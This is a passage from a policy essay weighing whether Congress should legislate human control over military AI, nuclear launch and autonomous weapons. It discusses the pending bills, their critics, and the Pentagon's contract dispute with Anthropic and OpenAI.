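Markey also kept the word *informing*, which is even harder to define. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that agreement on human control of launch has drawn attention away from the danger that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. An officer might approve a computer's warning without the time or knowledge to check it, and Markey's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as a human in the loop.

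Against Markey's amendment, then, the objection largely succeeds. Enactment would have made the phrase harder to repeal without making it any clearer. Several other bills do more than copy:

- Representative Lieu's 2023 amendment defined human control as people having the final say in selecting and engaging targets, as Kasperowicz (2023), in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, reported.
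- Senator Gillibrand's bill would let AI support but not replace human judgment in "high-consequence decisions." According to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), these include nuclear targeting, autonomous weapons, cyber operations with external effects and domestic surveillance.
- A House bill from July 2026, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for its first five years. It would exempt missile defense.

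Such additions don't remove every ambiguity. The House bill would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop," so a commander could choose the loosest of the three. The duty to check targets against a second source is much clearer, because an investigator could ask what the source was and whether anyone consulted it. Existing policy provides no such test.

The proposed HALO Act would do more to enforce the pledge than to define its terms. It turns the pledge's wording into a ban on using AI to remove a human from the actions the pledge covers. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, it would also protect whistleblowers, require regular reports to Congress and make the Pentagon fix fielded systems that fall short. People could still disagree about which actions are critical, but the Pentagon would have to examine its systems and account for the results.

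### A cheap way to take a position

A member of Congress who sponsors a ban on robots launching nuclear weapons will offend few voters, won't have to cancel any known program, and will get attention for taking a stand. When a bill carries so little political risk and brings some reward, its introduction is weak evidence that anyone expects it to change military conduct.

The 2023 bill fits this description fairly well. In Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear*, Markey said humans alone should launch nuclear weapons, "not robots," and Buck called launch by AI without human control "reckless." Neither statement identified a program the bill would stop. Supporters have also exaggerated the importance of what did pass. Encode, an advocacy group, presented section 1638 in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first US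 policy on AI in nuclear command and control, and said it kept final authorization "firmly under human control." The nuclear pledge was already two years old, and section 1638 is only a statement of policy.

However, a member of Congress who sponsors a bill for publicity can still write a binding rule. Some of the newer bills would also burden the military, since commanders would need time to check targets against another source and the Pentagon would have to pay to repair weapons that didn't comply.

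A declaration that orders nothing may still have an effect if it changes what people in the military expect. Engineers choose a weapon's basic design years before anyone fields it. If they expect Congress to reject a system with no human step, they have a reason to include one from the start. An officer asked to plan for automated launch could cite the declaration when objecting. If nobody designs, plans or argues differently because of the declaration, it is only symbolic.

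The Directive's history suggests that expectations about policy do matter, even when they're mistaken. Some officers wrongly believed that it required a human in the loop, and former insiders writing in War on the Rocks blamed such myths for slowing the Pentagon's work on autonomy. The nuclear pledge may have had a similar effect. When McGuire suggested the idea in 2021, Pentagon staff found it odd, but within five years a spokesperson was repeating it as the department's settled position. AI advanced enormously over the same period, so the pledge can't fully explain the change. Both examples involve executive policies, so they show that a declaration can influence the military, but not that a statute would influence it more.

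### When the claim would hold

For a statute to add nothing, several things would have to be true together:

- Future presidents and defense secretaries would keep the present policies, or replace them with ones at least as strict.
- The United States would remain confident that its leaders and forces could survive an attack and respond, so that automated retaliation stayed unattractive.
- Congress would copy the existing wording without adding definitions, tests or duties.
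- Officers, engineers and contractors would treat a statute no differently from a department policy.

The claim that a statute would add nothing is plausible today for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because commanders reject automating it and a text like Markey's 2024 amendment would add almost nothing to existing policy. The claim is much weaker for autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon wants more autonomy and the Senate committee text would add duties that the Directive lacks. In both cases, a law that only repeated the policy would start to matter once an administration wanted to abandon that policy.

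## The case that a statute would do harm

Other critics expect a statute to do harm, but they disagree about how. Some officials and defense specialists think Congress would tie the military to rules that slow it down or become outdated. People who want stricter arms control worry instead that a law modeled on the Directive would give Congress's approval to weapons they want to restrict.

### Speed in nuclear command

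McGiffin and Lowther argued in 19FortyFive that the 2023 nuclear launch bill would delay information a president needs. The nuclear command, control and communications network links more than 100 systems, they wrote, and a machine-learning program inside one of them would have a specific function, not "god-like control." It might compare readings from two radars or speed up a message. Faster missiles shorten the warning of an attack, they said, so software that saved even two minutes would give the president more time to think. They also objected that rivals would learn from the bill what the United States won't do.

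The bill's text supports little of the argument about speed. Its spending ban covered launching and targeting weapons, and software that compares radar readings or carries the president's order does neither. The article quotes a summary of the bill that mentions only "launch by an automated system without meaningful human control." But by the end, it argues against a ban on "any artificial intelligence in the NC3 decision system," which the bill didn't contain.

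The nuclear pledge is more likely to slow data processing than the bill was, because it also covers actions critical to *informing* the president. Objections to the bill over slower data processing therefore apply more strongly to the pledge, which is already policy.

Software that helps choose targets is a harder case. If it drew up a list of targets and an officer approved the list after a quick look, a lawyer could reasonably ask whether that control was "meaningful," and a cautious program manager might drop a useful tool to avoid the question. The bill would also probably have blocked the preplanned, automated retaliation that McGiffin and Lowther wanted to keep available. They are right that the bill would have removed an option, but its sponsors intended that.

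The objection fits the Senate committee text better, because its ban on using AI for the launch decision has no exception for systems under human control. If Pentagon lawyers read the ban as covering advice on the decision, it could prohibit software that helps officers judge whether an attack is real. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that allows AI to inform the decision.

### Definitions that go out of date

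For conventional weapons, the main worry about rigidity is that Congress would define the technology as it exists when the law is written, and engineers would later build systems that the definition doesn't fit.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, gives a current example. They argue that people still apply the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile that does the damage, although the software commanding it may soon choose the target. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers. It now combines reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, in a war where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions from detection through attack. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets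 by itself, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one."

Bondar and Mande argue for changing the Directive, which NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to review every year. But their example shows how a statute could cause trouble. If Congress enacted the present definition and officials kept applying it only to munitions, the software would go without the senior review until Congress acted again. The law would then control too little, whereas most people who complain about rigidity worry that it would control too much.

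The Pentagon may not update its rules faster than Congress does. It left the 2012 Directive largely unchanged for ten years, while Congress passes a defense act every year. The House has already started on the problem CSIS describes. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software for developing targets.

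Senator Schiff's HALO Act, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has better examples of rigidity. It would require AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025." The fixed date would keep an administration from weakening the standard by rewriting the principles. But if a principle proved unworkable, the Pentagon would have to ask Congress to change the requirement.

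Some of the bill's wording could cause problems from the start. The Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon uses the words "select and engage," while the HALO Act's uses "identify, select, or engage." Because of the "or," a literal reading could include a fire-and-forget missile, which engages its target unaided. The sponsors probably don't intend this, since the bill has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons.

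The bill would also have a "designated commander" review any attack on a target that nobody had previously authorized. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, so a request to strike a newly discovered truck could, in theory, go to a four-star general. The deputy secretary of defense could correct a mistake like that alone if it were in the Directive, but correcting it in a statute would take another act of Congress.

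Under Schiff's HALO Act, an uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that a person had already selected. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, favors legal limits on these weapons but calls jammed or severed communications the strongest military case for autonomy. A drone that can choose its own targets can continue its mission when an enemy cuts the link. But nobody can call it back if it makes a mistake, and ARI considers the risk of unintended attacks and escalation highest when communications are lost. The bill's rule is the cautious choice, but it would let an enemy with good jammers stop American drones from attacking new targets.

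### A five-second rule

In an April 2026 paper, ARI asked Congress for an unusually specific law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, provided they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defenses that have to react at once, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

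The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. ARI's sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friendly forces from enemy ones. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time helps little. Five seconds is therefore a compromise, and some of the evidence for it comes from a setting quite unlike combat.

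ARI's account of past accidents suggests that a five-second delay may be too short. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the battery's operator had less than ten seconds to act. ARI writes that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when operators have ten seconds or less. It acknowledges that the delay would not guarantee real oversight, but presents it as a precondition because training and a well-designed screen don't help someone who has no time to think.

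The rule would hamper the military more when a weapon finds its target late. A drone that recognizes a truck a minute before reaching it can contact an operator on the way without delaying the attack. But if the drone rounds a building and meets an enemy vehicle, the chance to strike may pass while it waits for an operator. If a weapon is out of contact, the delay would be pointless because no operator could respond.

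Unlike the Directive, ARI's proposal would also make human approval of each attack the default and require a waiver or an exclusion for anything else. That shift in the burden of justification might matter more than the number of seconds, and it would be less likely to go out of date.

### Objections from the White House and industry

The White House opposes the milder of the two texts in Congress, section 1524 of the House defense bill, which would make the Pentagon update the Directive. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued the day before the House passed the bill, says the section contains "imprecise language" and requires metrics for things that are hard to measure, such as the degree of "human involvement." It makes the same complaint about the section's rules for decision-support software. It says the resulting "overly bureaucratic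 approach" would discourage innovation and slow the delivery of weapons that could save American lives.

The complaint about metrics is reasonable. If the Pentagon counted how often operators approved attacks, an operator who approved a hundred in an hour without reading them would look more involved than one who studied five and rejected two. But the metrics seem to be a late addition. The May draft from the House Armed Services Committee, which has the same title, doesn't include them. It leaves the secretary to write "appropriate and operationally responsive" requirements, calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after their software changes, and doesn't require the Pentagon to suspend any program in the meantime. Removing the metrics would address the most specific part of the objection.

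The administration argues that the rules in section 1524 would be cumbersome, but it doesn't oppose codification in general. In the same statement, it thanks the House committee for provisions that codify the president's actions, and it strongly supports making "Department of War" the legal name. It raises constitutional objections to limits on reorganizing military commands, but none to section 1524. Its argument about cumbersome rules would apply more strongly to the Senate committee text, which would set requirements itself instead of leaving them to the secretary.

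Companies have had other priorities in this year's bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objected to limits on stock buybacks by defense contractors and to a presumption that the government holds broad rights to the technical data that contractors deliver. The dispute over data rights could affect autonomous weapons. The Senate committee text would require records of a weapon's targeting logic, and investigators would learn less from them if the manufacturer could withhold the underlying software.

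### The charge that a law would legitimize the weapons

People who want to prohibit autonomous weapons would see a law that copied the Directive as a setback. Human Rights Watch, for example, has long campaigned for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The Directive permits such weapons if they pass a review. If Congress enacted the same conditions, it would imply that weapons meeting them were acceptable, and American diplomats could cite the law when they resisted a treaty.

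The Senate committee text is open to this criticism because, according to the Arms Control Association, it largely endorses the weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary describes the proposed command for autonomous systems as encouraging the Pentagon "to adopt the future of warfare."

A statute allowing autonomous weapons could also remove a restraint on them, because officers would find it harder to maintain their mistaken belief that policy requires a human in the loop.

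But Congress already pays for these weapons, so declining to legislate would not withhold its approval. ARI points out that the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems have been able to select and engage targets under some conditions for decades. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the department then requested a fiscal year 2027 budget of about $54 billion for it. If Congress provided even part of that money without enacting rules, it would be endorsing the weapons unconditionally.

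A related fear is that legislators will pass a weak law and then lose interest. Recent experience is evidence against this, since Congress added a reporting duty in each of the last three defense acts and members then introduced more bills. But reporting duties are easier to pass than bans, so stricter limits may not follow.

The Arms Control Association's article doesn't urge Congress to reject the Senate text. Other critics, such as the Center for American Progress and Wilbanks and Chappell, would prefer a stronger law, but they haven't argued that a weak one would be worse than none.

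### Waivers, expiry dates and minimum standards

Congress has standard ways to make a law more flexible, and each of them weakens the law somewhat.

A waiver lets an official set a rule aside in a particular case, and how well it works depends largely on who that official is. The Directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary of defense, while ARI would leave them to operational commanders, with notice to Congress similar to the reports it already gets on cyber operations and covert action. A commander knows the situation better than an official in Washington, but also has more reason to waive the rule. If every commander waived it for a whole campaign, the rule would have no effect. Congress could limit each waiver to one operation, or make it lapse after 30 days unless someone more senior renewed it.

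A waiver makes much less sense for nuclear launch. Officials would want to use it during an attack that leaves almost no time to respond, which is when a mistake by the machine would be most dangerous.

A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The House bill of July 2026 includes a version of this, a five-year limit on target checks. Expiry dates suit rules that depend on current technology, such as a required number of seconds, but they also let opponents end a rule by doing nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire in December 2026. The White House and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both want to keep it, but they have had to ask Congress for an extension in this year's defense bill. Supporters of a human control rule with a sunset clause would face the same problem, possibly under a president who wanted the rule to lapse.

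Congress can also set a duty in law and leave the details to the Pentagon. The House draft does this by requiring the secretary to write criteria for sorting systems by their autonomy and the consequences of their use. The Pentagon can update such criteria as technology changes, but this also lets the department decide which systems its own duty covers. One remedy would be to let officials add systems to the law's definition but not remove any. The Pentagon could then add the targeting software that concerns CSIS without waiting for Congress.

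ARI's other proposal would require the developer of an AI system to document its training data, the conditions in which it tends to fail, and the uses for which it should not be fielded before the Pentagon awarded a contract. To show why this matters, ARI cites Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. Its image recognition was trained on pictures of places such as Afghanistan and did poorly over Ukraine until developers obtained Ukrainian images. Congress would set the topics that developers must cover, but the information they provide could change with each product.

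ARI describes its decision window as a "statutory floor," a minimum that the Pentagon can exceed and a later Congress can raise. This is the best reply to the objection that a law would entrench permission for autonomous weapons. Congress could also state that nothing in the law authorizes a weapon or an attack that other law forbids. That would answer the legal part of the objection, but American diplomats could still point to the statute as evidence that Congress accepts autonomous weapons.

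### Where each charge applies

If "appropriate levels of human judgment" lets the Pentagon field whatever weapons it likes, the phrase can't also keep the Pentagon from fielding one it needs. The White House's complaint that the House section is both imprecise and burdensome is consistent with this, because a vague duty to measure human involvement could take up a great deal of staff time without changing or restricting any weapon.

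A bill has many clauses, so each group of critics can be right about different parts of it.

| Clause | Where it appears | Charge that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Senate committee text | Too loose, because officials decide what is appropriate |
| Call to "maximize uses" | Senate committee text | Too loose, because it encourages use and limits nothing |
| A means for operators to intervene | Senate committee text | Too tight for weapons that must work while jammed, unless a preset time limit counts |
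| Ban on AI in the decision to launch | Senate committee text | Too tight if it covers warning and advice |
| No launch without meaningful human control | 2023 nuclear launch bill | Too tight mainly for retaliation planned in advance and carried out by machine |
| No new targets after losing contact | HALO Act | Too tight where an enemy can jam communications |
| Ethical principles as of January 2025 | HALO Act | Too tight if the principles go out of date |
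| Metrics for human involvement | House bill | Too tight as paperwork, too loose as a limit |
| Five seconds for a human decision | ARI proposal | Too tight at close range, too loose if commanders waive it routinely |

The standard of human judgment is the hardest clause to settle because a precise definition would satisfy the arms control critics but give the Pentagon less room to decide case by case. Other clauses are easier to fix. Negotiators could delete the call to "maximize uses" without delaying any weapon, and they could allow AI to inform nuclear decisions but not make them.

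## The case for a statute

Many members of Congress who want a statute also want the military to use more AI. Senator Slotkin supports fielding it "at speed and at scale" (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, 2026). Coons and Reed (2026) warn in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that the United States could lose a "decisive military advantage" if it fails to match China and Russia. These members disagree with the Pentagon mainly about who should set the limits and who should be able to remove them.

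### A rule that one official can rewrite

The sponsors of the 2023 nuclear launch bill wanted to preserve a policy they agreed with. Their press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, described the bill as protection against "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. They didn't claim that existing policy let AI launch a weapon, so the objection that policy already requires human control misses their purpose. Sunny Gandhi of Encode made a related point when Congress enacted section 1638. He said that until then "zero laws" had governed AI in nuclear weapons systems.

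The worry became more concrete for autonomous weapons in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that the same memorandum told the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. Senator Kelly's provision would set a minimum, because a rewritten Directive could not drop the senior review if Congress had made it law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that the provision would effectively override the new version by keeping humans in the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That overstates its effect, because the policy it copies doesn't require a human at each step.

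Supporters give different reasons for keeping humans in charge. Slotkin's office argues that some decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making." Representative Beyer said in a press release quoted by Axios that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person. The Coons-Reed bill, by contrast, would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold," according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

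If machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, Slotkin and Beyer would still want a person to decide, but the reliability argument would be a reason to relax the rule. The case for a statute is weaker if the rule is meant to last only until the technology improves, since the Pentagon could update its own policy as test results came in. Coons and Reed could answer that the Pentagon shouldn't be the only judge of when its weapons are reliable enough.

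Supporters also expect a statute to outlast a change of administration because it is harder to undo than an executive policy. Other countries might also find a law more convincing if breaking or repealing it is harder for a government than abandoning a policy. Both claims are about how governments behave, so the text of a bill can't prove them.

### Deciding in public

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made the argument about public accountability a week before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came to a head. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he objected that a defense secretary and a company's chief executive were settling the terms of military AI between themselves, "with no democratic input and no durable constraints."

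Rozenshtein didn't want Anthropic to make the decision either. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose which missions it could fly. A president elected in 2028 should likewise be free to drop Elon Musk's xAI if it refused to let the government use its models for civil rights enforcement. A company's refusal also accomplishes little if the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, whereas a law would apply to every supplier.

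Judge Rita Lin also declined to settle the matter in Anthropic's case. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she wrote that questions about autonomous weapons and the extent of lawful uses were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation." Cato concluded that they belong to Congress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who opposed Anthropic's limits, had also named Congress as one of the bodies that could properly set new limits.

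Congress can already question officials in public, but their answers don't bind anyone. At one hearing, Kelly asked how AI contributed to targeting in the war with Iran and how much humans were involved before a strike, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot," as The Independent's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reported, but neither the Directive nor any statute requires that.

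The Independent also quotes Slotkin telling officials at a hearing that they had "really no guidelines" and "really no law," and that Congress was to blame. Slotkin was wrong about the guidelines, because the Directive had existed since 2012, but nearly right that there was no law.

The way Congress is handling this year's bill weakens the argument. The Senate committee wrote its text almost entirely in closed session, and the full Senate may never debate it. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said that getting limits into the committee's base text was a sign of agreement between the parties. That may be so, but the public didn't see the parties reach that agreement. Voters also can't learn much about a senator's position on the limits from a single vote on a huge defense bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly voted against the bill,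 which contained his own provision, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency over the Iran war.

A statute would still be more open than a contract. Anyone could read it, and members of Congress would have to vote for or against the bill that contained it. The Pentagon and its suppliers can keep most of a contract secret.

### A fixed standard for officers and inspectors

Slotkin once took part in a video encouraging service members to refuse illegal orders. Whether an order is illegal depends on the law, and an internal policy is a weak basis for refusing. If a defense secretary ordered the military to field an autonomous weapon without the senior review, an officer could object that the order violated the Directive. The secretary could then change the Directive, but couldn't remove the requirement alone if Congress had put it into law.

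Inspectors and auditors face a similar difficulty. They can report that a program ignored the Directive, but the department can respond by amending the Directive. A statute would hold the department to the same standard throughout an investigation.

Supporters of a statute often cite accountability. Senator Mark Kelly wants "statutory requirements" that preserve human judgment and accountability when the military develops, tests and uses autonomous weapons, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could face legal and ethical trouble if an autonomous system killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision.

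The war with Iran has shown how hard it can be to trace responsibility, even when people are involved. A strike that The Independent describes as probably American destroyed a girls' primary school and killed at least 175 people. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that outdated information had led the Pentagon's Maven software to select the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. "People failed to update a database," he wrote, in a passage that O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote.

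If Baker is right, requiring a person to approve the strike might not have saved the school, because that person could have relied on the same outdated record. A duty to check the target against a separate, current source would have been more likely to save it. The Senate committee text wouldn't require that check, but its rules on keeping targeting records and reporting failures could help investigators find the error and prevent another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* calls the draft's provisions on review, verification and failure reporting "foundational infrastructure."

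A fixed standard can still be unclear. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization," according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). But the office's one-page summary describes humans setting the "left and right parameters" of lethal force. An officer who told a drone to attack any tank within a certain area would have set parameters without authorizing any particular attack.

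The House bill from July has the same problem. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises a "clear legal requirement" of appropriate levels of human judgment, but the government has called that last phrase deliberately flexible. An inspector could rely on Congress not to change the wording during an inquiry, but would still have to ask the Pentagon what it meant.

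### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon announced contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, as part of its new AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Under that language, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general. The strategy didn't cancel the existing policy on human control, but Defense One warned that commanders might interpret that policy differently or ignore it.

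The military also reportedly used Claude that month in the raid that captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. According to reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict other operations.

On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic complained the Pentagon's latest contract language made "virtually no progress" on its two limits.

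Anthropic refused on February 26, and Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he accepted that full autonomy might prove critical to national defense but said current AI was "simply not reliable enough."

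Amodei also said that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its limits. He noted that officials were treating Claude as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation the same day and made it formal on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Rozenshtein noted in February that the government had issued only one earlier order under the 2018 procurement security law, against a Swiss company with reported Russian ties.

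Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts on March 9, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. In August, Lin struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

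The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, under the 2018 law, by 2 to 1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models might shut down during military operations. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

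Whatever the full court does, the case concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and won't settle which military uses of AI are lawful. Coons and Reed introduced their bill partly in response to the dispute. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) accuses the Pentagon of trying to "blacklist and discriminate against" AI companies that insist on safeguards.

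### What "any lawful use" allows

The Directive is internal policy, not law. If a supplier has agreed to let the Pentagon use its product for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon could break the Directive without breaching the contract, as long as it broke no statute, treaty or other binding rule. Courts sometimes hold agencies to their own regulations, but a supplier would have trouble enforcing an internal order that gives it no rights.

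OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in the agreement it reached with the Pentagon on February 27. The part of the contract published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The contract also cites the January 2023 version of the Directive.

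Adding "Department policy" helps less than it might seem to, because the Directive requires human judgment rather than human control. The Pentagon can also change its policies "whenever it wants," as Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so its models would have to meet current standards even if the Pentagon later weakened them. Howard and Versweyveld disagree, arguing that the sentence about the Directive only describes current policy and doesn't make it part of the contract. They also argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. Parties who want the law at signing to keep applying normally add a "freezing clause," and the published text has none.

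One example is a 1911 Supreme Court case. A railroad had given a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honoring them, and the Court ruled for the railroad.

This is good evidence that a new law can restrict an old contract. It is less direct evidence that a looser Pentagon policy would expand what OpenAI has agreed to. That depends on the wording of the whole contract, and OpenAI has published only part of it. The unpublished clauses may offer more protection.

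The table applies these readings to a weapon that uses a supplier's AI model. The last column assumes that Congress has codified the senior review and that no exemption or waiver applies.

| What the Pentagon does | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's published wording | Either contract after codification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the senior review | Probably allowed | Disputed | Not allowed |
| Removes the review from the Directive, then fields the weapon | Allowed | Allowed on Howard and Versweyveld's reading | Not allowed |
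| Fields an approved weapon that selects its own targets | Allowed | Allowed unless policy requires human control | Allowed |

Reading "lawful" as lawful at the time of use undermines OpenAI's position but helps the case for a statute. Under that reading, a new statute would narrow what every "any lawful use" contract allows at once, without new negotiations. Even a supplier with fewer scruples than Anthropic couldn't permit the Pentagon to do something that Congress had banned.

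But the last row matters to Anthropic. The Senate committee text's limit on domestic use would address much of what Amodei feared about surveillance. The text would still allow fully autonomous weapons that met the standard of human judgment, so a company that accepted "any lawful use" would have to allow them too. Senator Gillibrand's bill, which NOTUS reports would bar most fully autonomous weapons, comes closer to Anthropic's position.

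### The Pentagon's denial

In response to Anthropic's fears, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the department held that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and that a supplier shouldn't build its own restrictions into the product.

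Some evidence supports this account. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any other frontier model in autonomous weapons. The department was also evidently willing to accept at least one explicit limit, since in early March it agreed to add a clause to OpenAI's contract barring deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies.

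However, Parnell's wording could still allow weapons that choose their own targets, because "human involvement" could mean only that an officer decided to send the weapon out. The word "illegal" may also not cover the government buying Americans' data and analyzing it in bulk, which *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argues is lawful. The new clause in OpenAI's contract addresses that practice, but only for OpenAI's models.

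The Pentagon's denial also describes what current officials intend, and it doesn't bind their successors. If the department doesn't want these uses, as it says, it has little reason to oppose a law against them. A statute would resolve its complaint that a private company was setting military policy, because Congress would set the limits instead. But the White House objects to the milder provision in the House bill, so its opposition isn't only to a company setting limits.

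### What a supplier or employee could do with a law

A supplier can't object to an unlawful use it doesn't know about, and much military work is classified. OpenAI says running its models in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff, lets it check independently that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. A national security lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post doubted that OpenAI's staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive work.

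If a supplier did discover a use it considered illegal, Pentagon lawyers might disagree. The supplier would have a fairly clear case under a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one under a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. But NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* (2026) reports that, under NSPM-11, no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military uses unless the government approves. A supplier might therefore have the right to end its contract but no practical way to immediately stop the military from using its system. It might also face retaliation. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

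An employee who suspected a violation could refuse the work, resign or take the evidence to an inspector general or Congress. A complaint that the Pentagon had broken a law would carry more weight than one that it had broken its own policy or a company's terms of use. But the employee would still need access to the evidence and protection from punishment, which a statute that only banned certain uses would not provide.

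A law would probably help suppliers more before they sign a contract than after. Anthropic had to defend limits it had written itself, and even a supporter of its lawsuit, writing in Lawfare, thought they needed "some refinement." If Congress had already banned a use, the company wouldn't have to negotiate over it, and the Pentagon couldn't punish the company for refusing it without admitting that it wanted to break the law.

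## How the policies have fared without a statute

Supporters of a statute expect a future administration to weaken or abandon the policies. No administration has yet abandoned either policy. The Directive has been in force since 2012, through three changes of party in the White House, and the nuclear pledge has lasted through one. But in June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the Directive, and the new version is three months overdue.

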